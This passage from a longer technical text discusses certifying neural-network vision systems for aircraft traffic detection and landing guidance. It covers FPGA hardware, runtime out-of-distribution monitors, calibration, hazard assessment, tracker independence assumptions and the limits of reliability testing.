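Developers can instead design the circuits themselves. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip made for one purpose, which is efficient but expensive to develop. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a ready-made chip whose logic the buyer configures, and it may come with some certification evidence. In both cases, the developers write the logic as code that reviewers can inspect. They then have to verify that logic, and will probably also need their own instruction set for the chip and a compiler that translates a network into those instructions.

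Daedalean explored GPUs and ASICs before choosing FPGAs (Daedalean, 2024). Its Tensor Accelerator started from an open-source design and has its own instruction set and compiler. In mid-2022 it processed one image a second at a clock speed of 100 megahertz. By early 2023, Daedalean reported 6.4 to 7 images a second at 500 megahertz, just above the target of six.

Some of that gain came from changing the networks. Daedalean chose a precision that let each multiplier on the chip process two numbers at once, which gives a theoretical peak of 1.8 trillion multiplications a second across about 1,800 multipliers. Because the choice of precision depended on the hardware, there is good reason to settle it before training.

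That version handled only one camera per chip. Daedalean's *High Performance, Low SWaP, and Certifiable for Aviation* describes a four-camera reference design with Intel that combines a Core i7 processor with a larger Intel FPGA. Aviation Today's *Intel and Daedalean Machine Learning in Embedded Systems* (2023) reported laboratory and flight tests of the reference design. But according to Daedalean, the prototype used an FPGA from another maker, Xilinx, and the Intel chip's 670-megahertz speed came from emulation.

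Intel supplies a package of evidence for the Core i7 that supports approval up to level A. But the neural network runs on the FPGA, so Daedalean still has to produce the evidence for its own logic, instructions and compiler.

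## Checks made in flight

The error bound holds only for new images from the same distribution as the test data, even if the flight computer runs the network correctly. Images taken through a smeared lens, in unexpected snow or by a misaligned camera fall outside that distribution, but the network still returns a box or a set of numbers for each one.

Cima and colleagues describe this as a condition with two parts. The data sets must come from the operating distribution, and so must the images that reach the network in service. Developers can check the data sets on the ground, but checking the images in service takes a runtime monitor, a component that monitors another while it works. Here it performs out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising images unlike those that the training data should represent.

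### What a monitor can measure

A tile of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 colour values, and real photographs fill only a tiny, irregular part of the space of possible tiles. Statistical tests work badly with so many dimensions, so a monitor first reduces each image to a few numbers and tests those. Cima and colleagues consider several ways of doing this:

- **Operating parameters.** Other instruments supply the altitude, speed, location and time of day, and the monitor compares them with the operational domain.
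- **Image quality metrics.** The monitor calculates brightness (the average intensity), contrast (the spread of grey values) or entropy (how random the grey values are, which is a sign of texture). For traffic detection it should also do this for separate parts of the image, since glare can hide an aircraft in one corner while the overall average stays normal.
- **Principal component analysis.** This method finds the few directions in which the training images vary most and describes a new image by its position along them. The part of the image that this description leaves out can serve as a warning signal.
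- **Autoencoders.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. It should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the signal is the difference between the original and the copy.
- **Ensembles.** Several networks process the same image, and the signal is how much their answers differ. Networks that learned from the same data can also agree on the same mistake.

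Engineers can easily interpret a limit on brightness, but it captures little of what makes an image unusual. An autoencoder captures more, but engineers can't easily tell what its encodings mean or which ones are normal.

Because the image is reduced to a few numbers, the test can also show only that an image is unusual, not that it is normal. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a runway photograph, for example, would destroy the runway but leave the overall brightness, contrast and entropy unchanged. Pre-processing can also hide a fault from a monitor that measures only the corrected image, because software can brighten a dark image to the standard average but cannot restore the missing detail.

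Checking images one at a time also misses a change in proportions, such as a low sun in 2% of images instead of the expected 0.1%. Standard goodness-of-fit tests can detect this change by comparing a whole sample with the expected distribution. Among 10,000 independent images, about 200 would show a low sun instead of 10. The warning comes after many flights, so developers can use it to recalculate the guarantee but not to protect the flights already made.

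### Setting the threshold

Every monitor needs a threshold at which it raises the alarm. Suppose that an autoencoder's error averages 10 on familiar images and 15 on unfamiliar ones, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The possible thresholds then give these results:

| Threshold | Familiar images rejected | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
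| 13 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 14 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 50.0% |

Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. Reducing both takes a signal that separates the two groups better.

With a threshold of 14 and six images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every seven seconds. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, there would be about 33 false alarms for each real one. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove the isolated ones, but successive images are so similar that false alarms tend to come in runs, and waiting would also delay real warnings.

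### When the monitor fires

The simplest response to a failed check is to withdraw the output and report that it is unavailable. Both of Daedalean's systems already send status messages that could carry this report. A pilot can then look for traffic without help or break off the approach, but an autonomous aircraft needs another system that can take over.

ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, bases its whole safety argument on handing control to a simple, trusted recovery function when something goes wrong. A monitor watches a complex function that nobody has fully verified, and a switch makes the handover. In 2021 EASA did not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

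Cima and colleagues discuss an automated taxiing system with this design, which Cofer and colleagues described in 2020. A network finds the centreline, and the monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the centreline, if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. Cofer and colleagues did not trust the autoencoder enough to let safety depend on it.

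An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of braking to a stop. Recognising danger can also be as hard as the original task, since a monitor that notices every aircraft the network missed would itself be a traffic detector. Cima and colleagues argue that in such cases it is usually better to build that complexity into the main system. They add that even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that failures are detected, not that the system does its job. They therefore want a high assurance level for the network, the tracker and the out-of-distribution monitor together, with no reduction because an outer monitor limits the damage.

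This argument is strongest for traffic without transponders, because the other systems on board may not detect it. It is weaker for landing, because the camera's position estimate is easy to compare with satellite navigation, and this can expose an error even when the image looks ordinary.

### How reliable is the monitor itself?

Let $e$ be the network's error rate on familiar images, $q$ the share of flight images that are unfamiliar, and $m$ the share of those that the monitor accepts. Then

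$$\Pr[\text{undetected error}]\le e+q\,m$$

even if the network is wrong on every unfamiliar image. With $e=1\%$, $q=2\%$ and $m=10\%$, the limit is 1.2%. With $m=80\%$ it is 2.6%.

Developers can estimate $e$ and the false alarm rate from the same test set. Cima and colleagues also ask for a careful analysis of the probability that an unfamiliar image appears and goes undetected, which amounts to $q\,m$, but the public version of their report gives no figure. Estimating $m$ is difficult because it is an average over unfamiliar images, and nobody has a distribution from which to draw them. If someone could sample them fairly, they could also add them to the training data.

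Teams can use stand-ins, such as artificially spoiled images or flights in conditions outside the domain, but the resulting estimate holds only for those stand-ins. In the autoencoder example, a kind of fog that produced an average error of 12 instead of 15 would get past a threshold of 14 in 84% of cases, not 31%. More test images would not correct this, because the uncertainty is about which unexpected conditions will occur. Cautious developers would set $m$ to 1 in the safety argument and keep $q$ small through operating limits that ordinary instruments can check, such as height, time of day and distance from the runway. The monitor would then be an extra precaution for which they claim no credit.

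### Results on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried three monitors on a runway detector. They trained a small network on synthetic images from LARD, a public collection of runway images, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely, which happened on about 20% of the images.

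The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of the approach. The second checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against their ranges in the training data. The third compares values from the network's last layer with the stored ranges they take when the network is right, and raises an alarm when the values for a new detection fall outside those ranges.

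Dario and colleagues report how many errors each monitor caught and how many correct results it rejected. The figures below follow from theirs:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Network values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
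| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The monitors caught half of the errors but rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The first two monitors did hardly better than chance, and only the third was clearly more likely to reject a wrong result than a right one. The comparison is a little unfair to the position check, which enforces the operating limits whether or not the network works outside them. Even so, the results on the accepted images were nearly as unreliable as they were without the monitors.

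The image monitor should do better on abnormal images, so Dario and colleagues also tested it on images with added blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. With even slight noise, it rejected almost every image, including the 68% that the network got right. In the densest fog, it rejected 95% of images, although the network was wrong on only 29%. Under medium frosted blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 39%, but the monitor still rejected 19% of images, the same as without blur, and caught 16% of the errors. The value of $m$ therefore depends heavily on how the image is degraded.

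The monitor that checks the network's own values caught only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise. One likely reason is that it examines the boxes the network draws, and a missed runway has no box. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors still reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems. They used a small network and deliberately simple monitors, so better monitors are possible, but their results do not support giving such a monitor much credit in a safety calculation.

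EASA's guidance lists three things to monitor: the input, the output and the situation representation, which is the network's internal picture of the scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) focuses on the third. It proposes finding out which internal features a landing network relies on and discarding any estimate made when those features are absent. The check targets cases where the image looks normal and the network gives a confident answer without using those features. This is the right failure to address, but the check depends on having identified the features correctly, which is an explanation problem of the kind discussed below.

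### What a confidence of 90% means

The network's own confidence is the easiest signal to obtain. A classifier first calculates a raw score $v_i$ for each class and then usually converts the scores with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class 0.67. Doubling all three scores leaves the order unchanged but raises the first class to 0.87. An image of something that fits no class, such as a kite, still gets results that add up to 1.

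Cima and colleagues give examples for a traffic detector with three classes. In one, the network gives rotorcraft a score of 0.7, fixed-wing aircraft 0.2 and background 0.1, so it predicts a rotorcraft. In a less clear case, it predicts a fixed-wing aircraft with a score of only 0.4, because the other two classes get 0.3 each.

It is tempting to read the score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of a helicopter. That reading is valid only if the network is calibrated:

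$$\Pr[\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p]=p$$

Detections with a confidence of 90%, for example, should be right 90% of the time. Cima and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the true class scores above 0.5. This works for two classes, but with more, a fixed-wing prediction with a score of 0.4 could never count as correct, even if fixed-wing was the true class and scored highest. It makes more sense to check whether the highest-scoring class is the true one.

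To measure calibration, developers sort test detections into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that was right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

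The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap weighted by group size. Here it is $0.2\times0.05+0.3\times0.10+0.5\times0.10=0.09$. This network is overconfident. According to Guo and colleagues (2017), whom Cima and colleagues cite, modern training methods and larger networks have made poor calibration more common. Platt scaling, a simple remedy, adjusts the scores with a linear model fitted to the validation set.

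The adjustment is accurate only to the extent that the validation images match the conditions in flight. Suppose that detections with 90% confidence are correct 97% of the time in clear air and 62% of the time in haze, and that a fifth of the validation images show haze. The average is 90%, so the network passes the test, but on a flight entirely in haze only 62% of these detections would be correct.

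Calibration can fail even when every image looks familiar. If half of the validation tiles contain an aircraft, a calibrated score of 0.9 means that nine in ten tiles with that score contain one. If only one tile in 10,000 contains an aircraft in flight, about one in 1,100 tiles with the same score does. Developers can correct for this if they know how rare traffic is. Calibrating the detections also doesn't help when the network draws no box around an aircraft.

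A network's estimates of position and distance have no built-in confidence value, so developers have to train it to estimate a range. In quantile regression, they train it to predict a value that the truth should exceed only 5% of the time by penalising an estimate that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. They again check the range by counting how often the true value falls inside it. Daedalean's landing network failed this check on runways absent from its training data, where its estimated ranges were too narrow.

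Cima and colleagues consider the uncertainty that a network learns to predict meaningful only for familiar images. Some uncertainty comes from the image itself. A helicopter that covers one pixel will stay ambiguous however much data the developers collect. The rest comes from gaps in the training data, where the network has no examples from which to learn how large its errors are. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, build a pose estimator for landing around such predictions and present it as a step towards certification. A wide predicted range could trigger a warning, but a narrow one is reassuring only if something else has established that the image is familiar.

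### Explanations for developers and pilots

Explainability concerns what people can learn about how a system reaches its output. Cima and colleagues see it as useful for finding gaps in the data and for informing the people who develop, approve, fly with or investigate the system.

For the first use, developers look for signs that a network relies on the wrong thing. Cima and colleagues cite a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from dogs. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the answer, showed that the classifier relied on snow. One way to make such a map is to cover or blur one small part of the image at a time and see how the answer changes, as Daedalean did for its landing system. Developers can also search their data for the images that produce the highest scores, or have a computer generate an image that maximises a score. A generated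 "helicopter" that was mostly a company logo would show that the network had learned to rely on the logo in its training photographs.

These methods help developers find conditions that they forgot to specify, which the test set cannot reveal if it omits them too. Cima and colleagues compare them to a statistical test in which developers assume that the network uses its data wrongly and collect evidence until they can reject that assumption. The comparison overstates what the methods show, because a collection of convincing maps has no error rate or stated confidence.

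Cima and colleagues are more cautious about the visualization methods themselves. Viewing the network's filters, the small patterns it applies to an image, reveals little beyond the first layer. Generated images vary with the settings, and researchers tend to publish the ones that are easiest to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from untrained ones and from networks trained on scrambled labels. Some widely used methods, including guided backpropagation, produced similar maps in these comparisons, so their maps reveal little about what a network has learned. Cynthia Rudin made a related criticism with a photograph of a husky, for which the maps explaining "husky" and "flute" look much alike. People also tend to see what they expect in such pictures and may come to trust a system for no good reason. Cima and colleagues therefore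 want developers to set requirements before choosing a method, for example that the map must change when the network's weights or training labels do.

Pilots get something simpler, an enlarged picture of the detected object cut from the camera image. Cima and colleagues call it clear proof of a correct detection. It avoids the objections to saliency maps because it shows the pilot the evidence instead of explaining the network. A pilot would have recognised the traffic cone that the network took for a helicopter. Cima and colleagues also suggest using colour to distinguish measured positions from extrapolated ones.

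The picture is less useful at long range, where an aircraft covers only a few pixels and enlarging them adds no detail. When the network misses an aircraft, there is no picture. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that a missed aircraft may be the more dangerous error and that it is harder to explain why a network found nothing. They suggest showing where in the image the network's confidence came closest to the threshold. That could help an engineer after a flight, but a pilot would have to search a display full of such places, most of them empty sky.

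## From errors on single images to the failure rate of the system

Missing an aircraft in one image does not by itself put anyone in danger, because the tracker may pick it up in the next image or the pilot may see it. Certification rules limit how often a system may fail per flight hour, so developers have to work out how often errors on single images add up to a dangerous failure. In slides from November 2020, EASA summed up the 2020 report's view that traditional safety assessment works for neural networks "with some adaptations".

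### What can go wrong, and how badly

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the system's functions and grade how the failure of each would affect the aircraft and its occupants, without yet considering what caused the failure. Cima and colleagues identify five functions for the traffic system: detecting aircraft, tracking them, monitoring the system, exchanging data with the rest of the aircraft, and predicting and avoiding collisions.

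The grade depends on whether the output is missing or wrong, and on whether the pilot or another system notices. For traffic detection, it often also depends on whether another aircraft is on a collision course. The table combines Cima and colleagues' grades for traffic detection with Balduzzi and colleagues' grades for landing guidance. Where a cell has two grades, the first applies when there is no collision threat and the second when there is one.

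| Failure | Traffic, pilot display | Traffic, autonomous | Landing, pilot display | Landing, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output, noticed | Minor | Minor / hazardous | Minor | Minor |
| No output, unnoticed | Major / hazardous | Hazardous / catastrophic | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong output, noticed | Minor | Hazardous | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong output, unnoticed | Major / hazardous | Catastrophic | Major | Catastrophic |

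Losing landing guidance without a warning is only a minor failure for a pilot. The system operates only by day and in good visibility, so the pilot will soon notice the loss and can land by eye.

On an autonomous aircraft, a false detection can be as dangerous as a missed one. Cima and colleagues point out that the flight computer might push the nose down near the ground to avoid an aircraft that isn't there. Developers can usually reduce misses by lowering the confidence threshold and accepting more false detections. Here both errors can be catastrophic, so neither lowering nor raising the threshold is safe.

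The traffic list also contains lesser failures that apply only to the pilot display. If the system fails to switch itself off below 300 feet, aircraft on the ground can set off alerts during take-off or landing. Cima and colleagues grade this failure as major. Losing the small picture of the detected aircraft, or showing the wrong one, is minor because the picture is optional.

In assigning these grades, Cima and colleagues assume that the crew will watch for traffic as carefully with the system as without it. That is optimistic, since people tend to check less when a device is usually right. If pilots came to rely on the display, an unnoticed miss would be closer to catastrophic than hazardous. The assessment sensibly does not rely on air traffic controllers, who may not be watching the airspace where the system operates.

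The traffic list looks unfinished in two places. When an autonomous aircraft's systems identify the failure, the list grades a loss of traffic detection as minor if there is no threat but wrong detections as hazardous, although the aircraft could respond to both in the same way. And none of the 17 failure conditions belongs to the fifth function, avoiding collisions, where a wrong detection leads to a wrong manoeuvre.

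### Permitted rates and assurance levels

The published hazard lists give grades but no permitted rates. Those come from general guidance. EASA's AMC 25.1309 covers large aeroplanes, and the FAA's Advisory Circular 23.1309-1E covers small ones, with the mildest limits for its lightest class, typically aeroplanes with one piston engine:

| Severity | Usual assurance level | Large aeroplanes, per flight hour | Lightest class, per flight hour |
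|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

For the lightest class, level C is enough even for a catastrophic failure.

Engineers normally apply the rates to parts that break at random and the levels to design mistakes, for which they do not calculate a rate. A neural network does not fit neatly into either category. Cima and colleagues treat it as a sensor that is right on average but noisy on any single measurement, so its errors can count towards a failure rate as a radar's would. This makes sense for errors that come and go at random. But a network that mistakes every traffic cone for a helicopter has a fault much more like a bug, and the resulting failure rate depends on how often the aircraft encounters traffic cones.

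Engineers draw a fault tree by starting from one failure condition and branching down to its possible causes. In the first of two trees that Balduzzi and colleagues draw, the landing guidance disappears without a warning, which happens only if the guidance and the part that should report its failure both fail at once. The guidance itself may fail because the light sensor breaks, because the software cannot prepare the image, or because the network misses the runway so many times in a row that the tracker drops it. In the second tree, the guidance is wrong without a warning. Possible causes include a wrong width in the runway database, a pilot selecting the wrong runway, the tracker extrapolating a position for too long, and the system mistaking another object for a runway.

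When a failure requires two faults at once, engineers multiply their probabilities. If the guidance disappears on one approach in 1,000 and the warning fails on one in 1,000, both happen on one approach in a million. This holds only if the faults are independent. If a low sun can cause both the network and the monitor that should flag the image to fail, the two faults will coincide more often than that.

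Balduzzi and colleagues then assign a level to each function of the landing system:

| Function | Pilot display | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the runway | D | D |
| Providing guidance | C | A |
| Monitoring the system | C | A |

The autonomous column is an example, because autonomous landing was outside the scope of the project. Level D for detection also looks too low. The project's fault tree lists a false runway as a cause of wrong guidance, which EASA and Daedalean grade as a major failure with a pilot and a catastrophic one for an autonomous aircraft. Unless an independent check would catch the mistake, the detector should have the same level as the guidance that depends on it.

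For the traffic system, the partners kept the fault trees and the assigned levels confidential. Cima and colleagues want a high level for the network, tracker and monitor together, which by the usual table would be B for a pilot display and A for an autonomous aircraft. In a roadmap on its website, Daedalean instead aimed at level C for both systems as pilot aids, and at level B for landing an aircraft automatically in an emergency. Level C would fit the light aircraft that the company meant to equip first. One argument for B over A in an emergency system is that the system takes control only in the rare cases when the pilot no longer can.

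*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, by Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), applies the same kind of assessment to a more demanding case. Their hypothetical system, devised at General Electric companies for the FAA, steers an aircraft to the centre line after touchdown. They grade both lost steering and wrong steering as catastrophic, so the system gets level A, whether or not a pilot is there to override it.

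They also include failures that occur when every part works as designed. If the input filter correctly rejects an unfamiliar image, the network produces no output. On a pilot display this would make the system safer, since a missing answer is less dangerous than a wrong one. For an aircraft rolling down a runway at speed, both are catastrophic, and a stricter filter only replaces one with the other.

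### What the tracker assumes

At six images a second, a network that misses an aircraft in 10% of images does so about every 1.7 seconds. Without a tracker, nobody could use it. With one, a failure takes several misses in a row. Suppose that the system fails in an encounter if the network misses the other aircraft in five decisive images one after another. If the misses are independent, the chance is

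$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary software has turned a mediocre network into what looks like a very reliable system.

Now suppose that in 1% of encounters something lasting hides the aircraft, such as glare from the sun, and the network misses it in every image. For a share $g$ of such encounters, a miss rate $p$ in all others and $k$ misses in a row, the chance of failure is

$$g+(1-g)\,p^k = 0.01+0.99\times0.00001\approx0.01$$

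or about 1 in 100. That is a thousand times worse, yet the miss rate over all images has only risen from 10% to 10.9%. A test that counts errors on single images would hardly register the difference. Requiring ten misses in a row instead of five would not help either, because the glare outlasts both.

Balduzzi and colleagues make the independent calculation for a runway track that lasts five minutes, or 1,800 images. With a 10% miss rate and a tracker that gives up after five misses, the chance of losing the track at least once is about 0.016. After ten misses it is about $1.6\times10^{-7}$. They say that they assume independence for simplicity and that a complete assessment would include correlation. The effect of leaving it out is large. Keep the overall miss rate at 10%, but let each miss have a 50% chance of being followed by another:

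| Misses in a row before the tracker gives up | Chance of losing the track, independent misses | Chance of losing the track, clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.000016% | about 16% |

In the second row the answers differ by a factor of about a million, although the network has the same average error in both cases.

Balduzzi and colleagues also measured how long errors persist in the landing system. Averaged over the real approaches in the training data, an error in one of the runway's measurements took about 3 seconds, or 18 images, to fade. On one validation approach at Buochs, the error in one measurement took 6 seconds to fade. These are errors in the runway's geometry rather than missed detections, but the same haze or glare would probably affect both. Five images span less than a second, so they may give the tracker little more chance of a detection than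 a single image would.

Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. The network may fail on one image by accident, so that changing a single pixel would correct the answer, and it is then as likely to get the next image right as any other. It may also fail because the aircraft is in conditions that are inherently difficult or that the training data hardly covered, and then it will probably fail on the next image too. A tracker removes the accidental errors. For lasting ones, Cima and colleagues recommend measuring the average error separately in different parts of the operational domain, which again helps only with conditions that someone has identified.

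The same problem affects false detections. A spurious runway gets past the tracker only if several false boxes line up. Balduzzi and colleagues limit the chance of this by

$$(A\,p_{FP})^{n}$$

where $p_{FP}$ is the chance of a false box in one image, $A$ is the share of the image in which the boxes must fall and $n$ is the number of detections that the tracker requires. With 1% for both and five detections, the result is $10^{-20}$. But this formula covers only chance alignments, and the false runways on the test flights were mostly real objects that the network consistently mistook for runways. Balduzzi and colleagues expect proper data collection to eliminate these. Until it does, the formula describes the harmless part of the problem.

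A higher miss rate also makes the tracker slower to confirm a detection. If the tracker needs $n$ detections in a row and the network misses a share $p$ of images, the average wait is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

images. With 5% misses and five detections, the runway appears after about 5.8 images, just under a second. With 30% misses it takes 16.5 images, or 2.8 seconds.

### Filtering positions

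The landing system's second Kalman filter, which smooths position estimates, depends on related assumptions. It works best if the errors average zero, have a known spread and do not carry over from one image to the next. Averaging ten estimates with independent random errors cuts the scatter to about a third, but it does not reduce an error that all ten share.

Cima and colleagues concede that a generalization bound cannot establish the first assumption. It limits the size of the average error but does not show that errors in one direction cancel those in the other. Developers have to test this separately. If they find a systematic error, they have to correct the data or treat the affected conditions differently.

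The figures that Balduzzi and colleagues report cast doubt on the assumption that errors average zero, which they consider valid for their system. They calculate a range for the average error of each of the extractor's six outputs, supposing that a test set of a million images would show the same errors as their validation images. For four of the six outputs, the range excludes zero. The largest average error, for the horizontal position of the vanishing point, is about 0.28 times the uncertainty that the network reports, with a scatter of about 0.57 in the same units. Averaging over ten independent images would reduce the scatter to 0.18, which is smaller than the systematic error of 0.28.

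They then use these error figures to simulate the filter on one straight and one curved approach, with 20 runs of each. The raw position estimates were noisy, especially on the curved approach. A two-second moving average left some outliers there, but the Kalman filter removed them. The simulation needs few resources because it uses no images. The program takes the true position, calculates the six correct numbers, adds random errors and runs the filter.

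But the simulation left out the errors that would be hardest for a filter to handle. It drew an independent error for every image, although the measured errors last for seconds. Before calculating the error figures, Balduzzi and colleagues also removed one runway with clearly biased errors because it would have skewed the simulation, though aircraft in service may have to land on such runways. The simulation shows that the filter handles the kind of noise it was designed for, but not that the system meets its requirements. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete analysis would need a very large number of approaches.

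### What testing can show

Testing the whole system and counting its failures would avoid all these assumptions, but two papers from 1993 explain why this does not work for the strictest requirements. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, calculates how long such a test would take. By the 3/p rule, showing a failure rate below one in a billion flight hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

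Butler and Finelli also rejected the usual shortcut of combining several moderately reliable programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. Suppose that two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of the first program's failures have a cause that also makes the second fail, both fail about once in a million hours. Ruling out that 1% requires observing the pair for about as long as measuring their joint failure rate directly. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

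The tracker relies on the same shortcut. It combines five outputs that one network produces a few tenths of a second apart. These are likely to have more in common than the outputs of two separately written programs.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the theory of belief. Suppose that someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for $t$ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another $s$ hours without one is

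$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only one half. The chance of a failure in the next hour is about 1 in 1,000, so it would take about a billion failure-free hours to justify believing that the system fails once per billion hours. Anyone who believes this after a shorter test is relying mostly on what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as a careful development process, and found that it could not support such a low failure rate.

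Both papers are about conventional software, but their arguments depend only on counting failures, so they also apply to neural networks. The W-shaped process adds a kind of evidence that neither paper covers, but all of it concerns average errors on images. This evidence does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

The best reply is that the network doesn't have to reach such a figure. A detector that misses an aircraft causes harm only when there is an aircraft to miss, so part of the permitted rate comes from the rarity of encounters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a light aircraft or an airliner meets an aircraft without a transponder on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours. An unnoticed miss in such an encounter is hazardous with a pilot and catastrophic without one. The detector may then miss this many:

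| Use | Permitted rate per flight hour | Permitted misses | Encounters without a miss needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot display, lightest class | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Autonomous, lightest class | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Pilot display, large aeroplane | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Autonomous, large aeroplane | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

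The lasting glare in the earlier example, which spoils 1 encounter in 100, would be acceptable on a pilot display in the lightest class but would use up the whole allowance for an autonomous aircraft in that class. For an autonomous large aeroplane it would be a thousand times too frequent. A determined test campaign could cover the first three rows of the table but not the last, although each encounter must be separate and take place in realistic conditions, and staging thousands of them would be hard.

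The situation is similar for landing guidance. Wrong guidance that the pilot doesn't notice is a major failure. At one approach per flight hour, the limit for the lightest class of aeroplane is 1 such failure in 10,000 approaches. Showing that a system meets the limit takes 30,000 approaches, or ten times as many for a large aeroplane.

Developers might also want to count on the pilot and the other sensors to catch some misses, but for the pilot this would be double counting. A miss that would be catastrophic without a pilot already gets a milder grade, and so a higher allowed failure rate, because the pilot might see the other aircraft.

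The pilot's eyes and the camera also fail in similar conditions. If the camera misses 1 aircraft in 100 and the pilot misses 1 in 10, independent failures would leave 1 in 1,000 undetected. But if all the camera's misses happen in glare and the pilot misses half the aircraft in glare, 1 in 200 go undetected. Glare does not affect TCAS, but TCAS cannot detect aircraft without a transponder. Cima and colleagues therefore assume no help from other avoidance systems when they grade an unnoticed loss of detection on an autonomous aircraft. A radar would complement the camera better because it fails for different reasons.

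Extra copies of the same equipment help less. The steering system that Paul and colleagues study has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each with its own network. This protects against a broken camera but much less against darkness. The model they examine had an average squared error four to six times as large on night images as on images from the morning, the afternoon or an overcast day. If all three units used that model, darkness would make them all less accurate at the same time.

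Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) propose a way to keep such doubts in view. In their templates for safety arguments about systems that use machine learning, developers attach a confidence to each claim and then list its "defeaters", reasons why the claim might not hold, such as a missing hazard or insufficient test coverage. They admit that nobody has settled how to calculate with these doubts and that the judgement will often be qualitative. Even a rough calculation is instructive, though. Suppose developers are 90% sure that misses are independent and think that otherwise a lasting cause spoils 1% of encounters. Their expected failure rate is then

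$$0.9\times0.00001+0.1\times0.01\approx0.001$$

or 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, so further work on the network's average accuracy would hardly change the result.

### When the guidance steers the aircraft

All these calculations are open loop, meaning that they take the images recorded on a flight as given and count the errors. When an autopilot follows the guidance, the loop closes, because an error on one image moves the aircraft, which changes the next image. A pilot who follows the display closely also closes the loop, but can see the runway as well.

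In closed loop, the images that determine the out-of-sample error depend on the network. Write $\mathcal{X}_{\text{pilot}}$ for the images on approaches that a pilot flies and $\mathcal{X}_{\hat f}$ for those on approaches that the network's guidance flies. A test set of recorded flights estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}_{\text{pilot}}}\big[m(\hat f(x),f(x))\big]\quad\text{but safety depends on}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}_{\hat f}}\big[m(\hat f(x),f(x))\big]$$

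Recording more approaches, however many, does not make the first average equal to the second. If the developers retrain the network, the second average changes both because the network produces different outputs and because it receives different images.

For example, suppose a network accurately measures the aircraft's distance from the centre line up to 30 metres to either side, but gives the wrong side beyond that. Test pilots stay within 30 metres in 99% of images, so the network gets about 99% of the test set right. In service, a gust pushes the aircraft 35 metres to the right. The network outputs a position to the left, so the autopilot steers further right. Every later image is then of the kind the network gets wrong, though such images made up only 1% of the test set.

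Researchers who train machines to imitate human drivers know this effect well. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) showed that if a system makes mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$ on recordings of a human, the total penalty for its mistakes over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$ instead of $\varepsilon T$. With 540 images per landing approach and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about one bad image every two approaches in open loop. If the aircraft never recovered from a mistake, about 123 images per approach would be bad on average.

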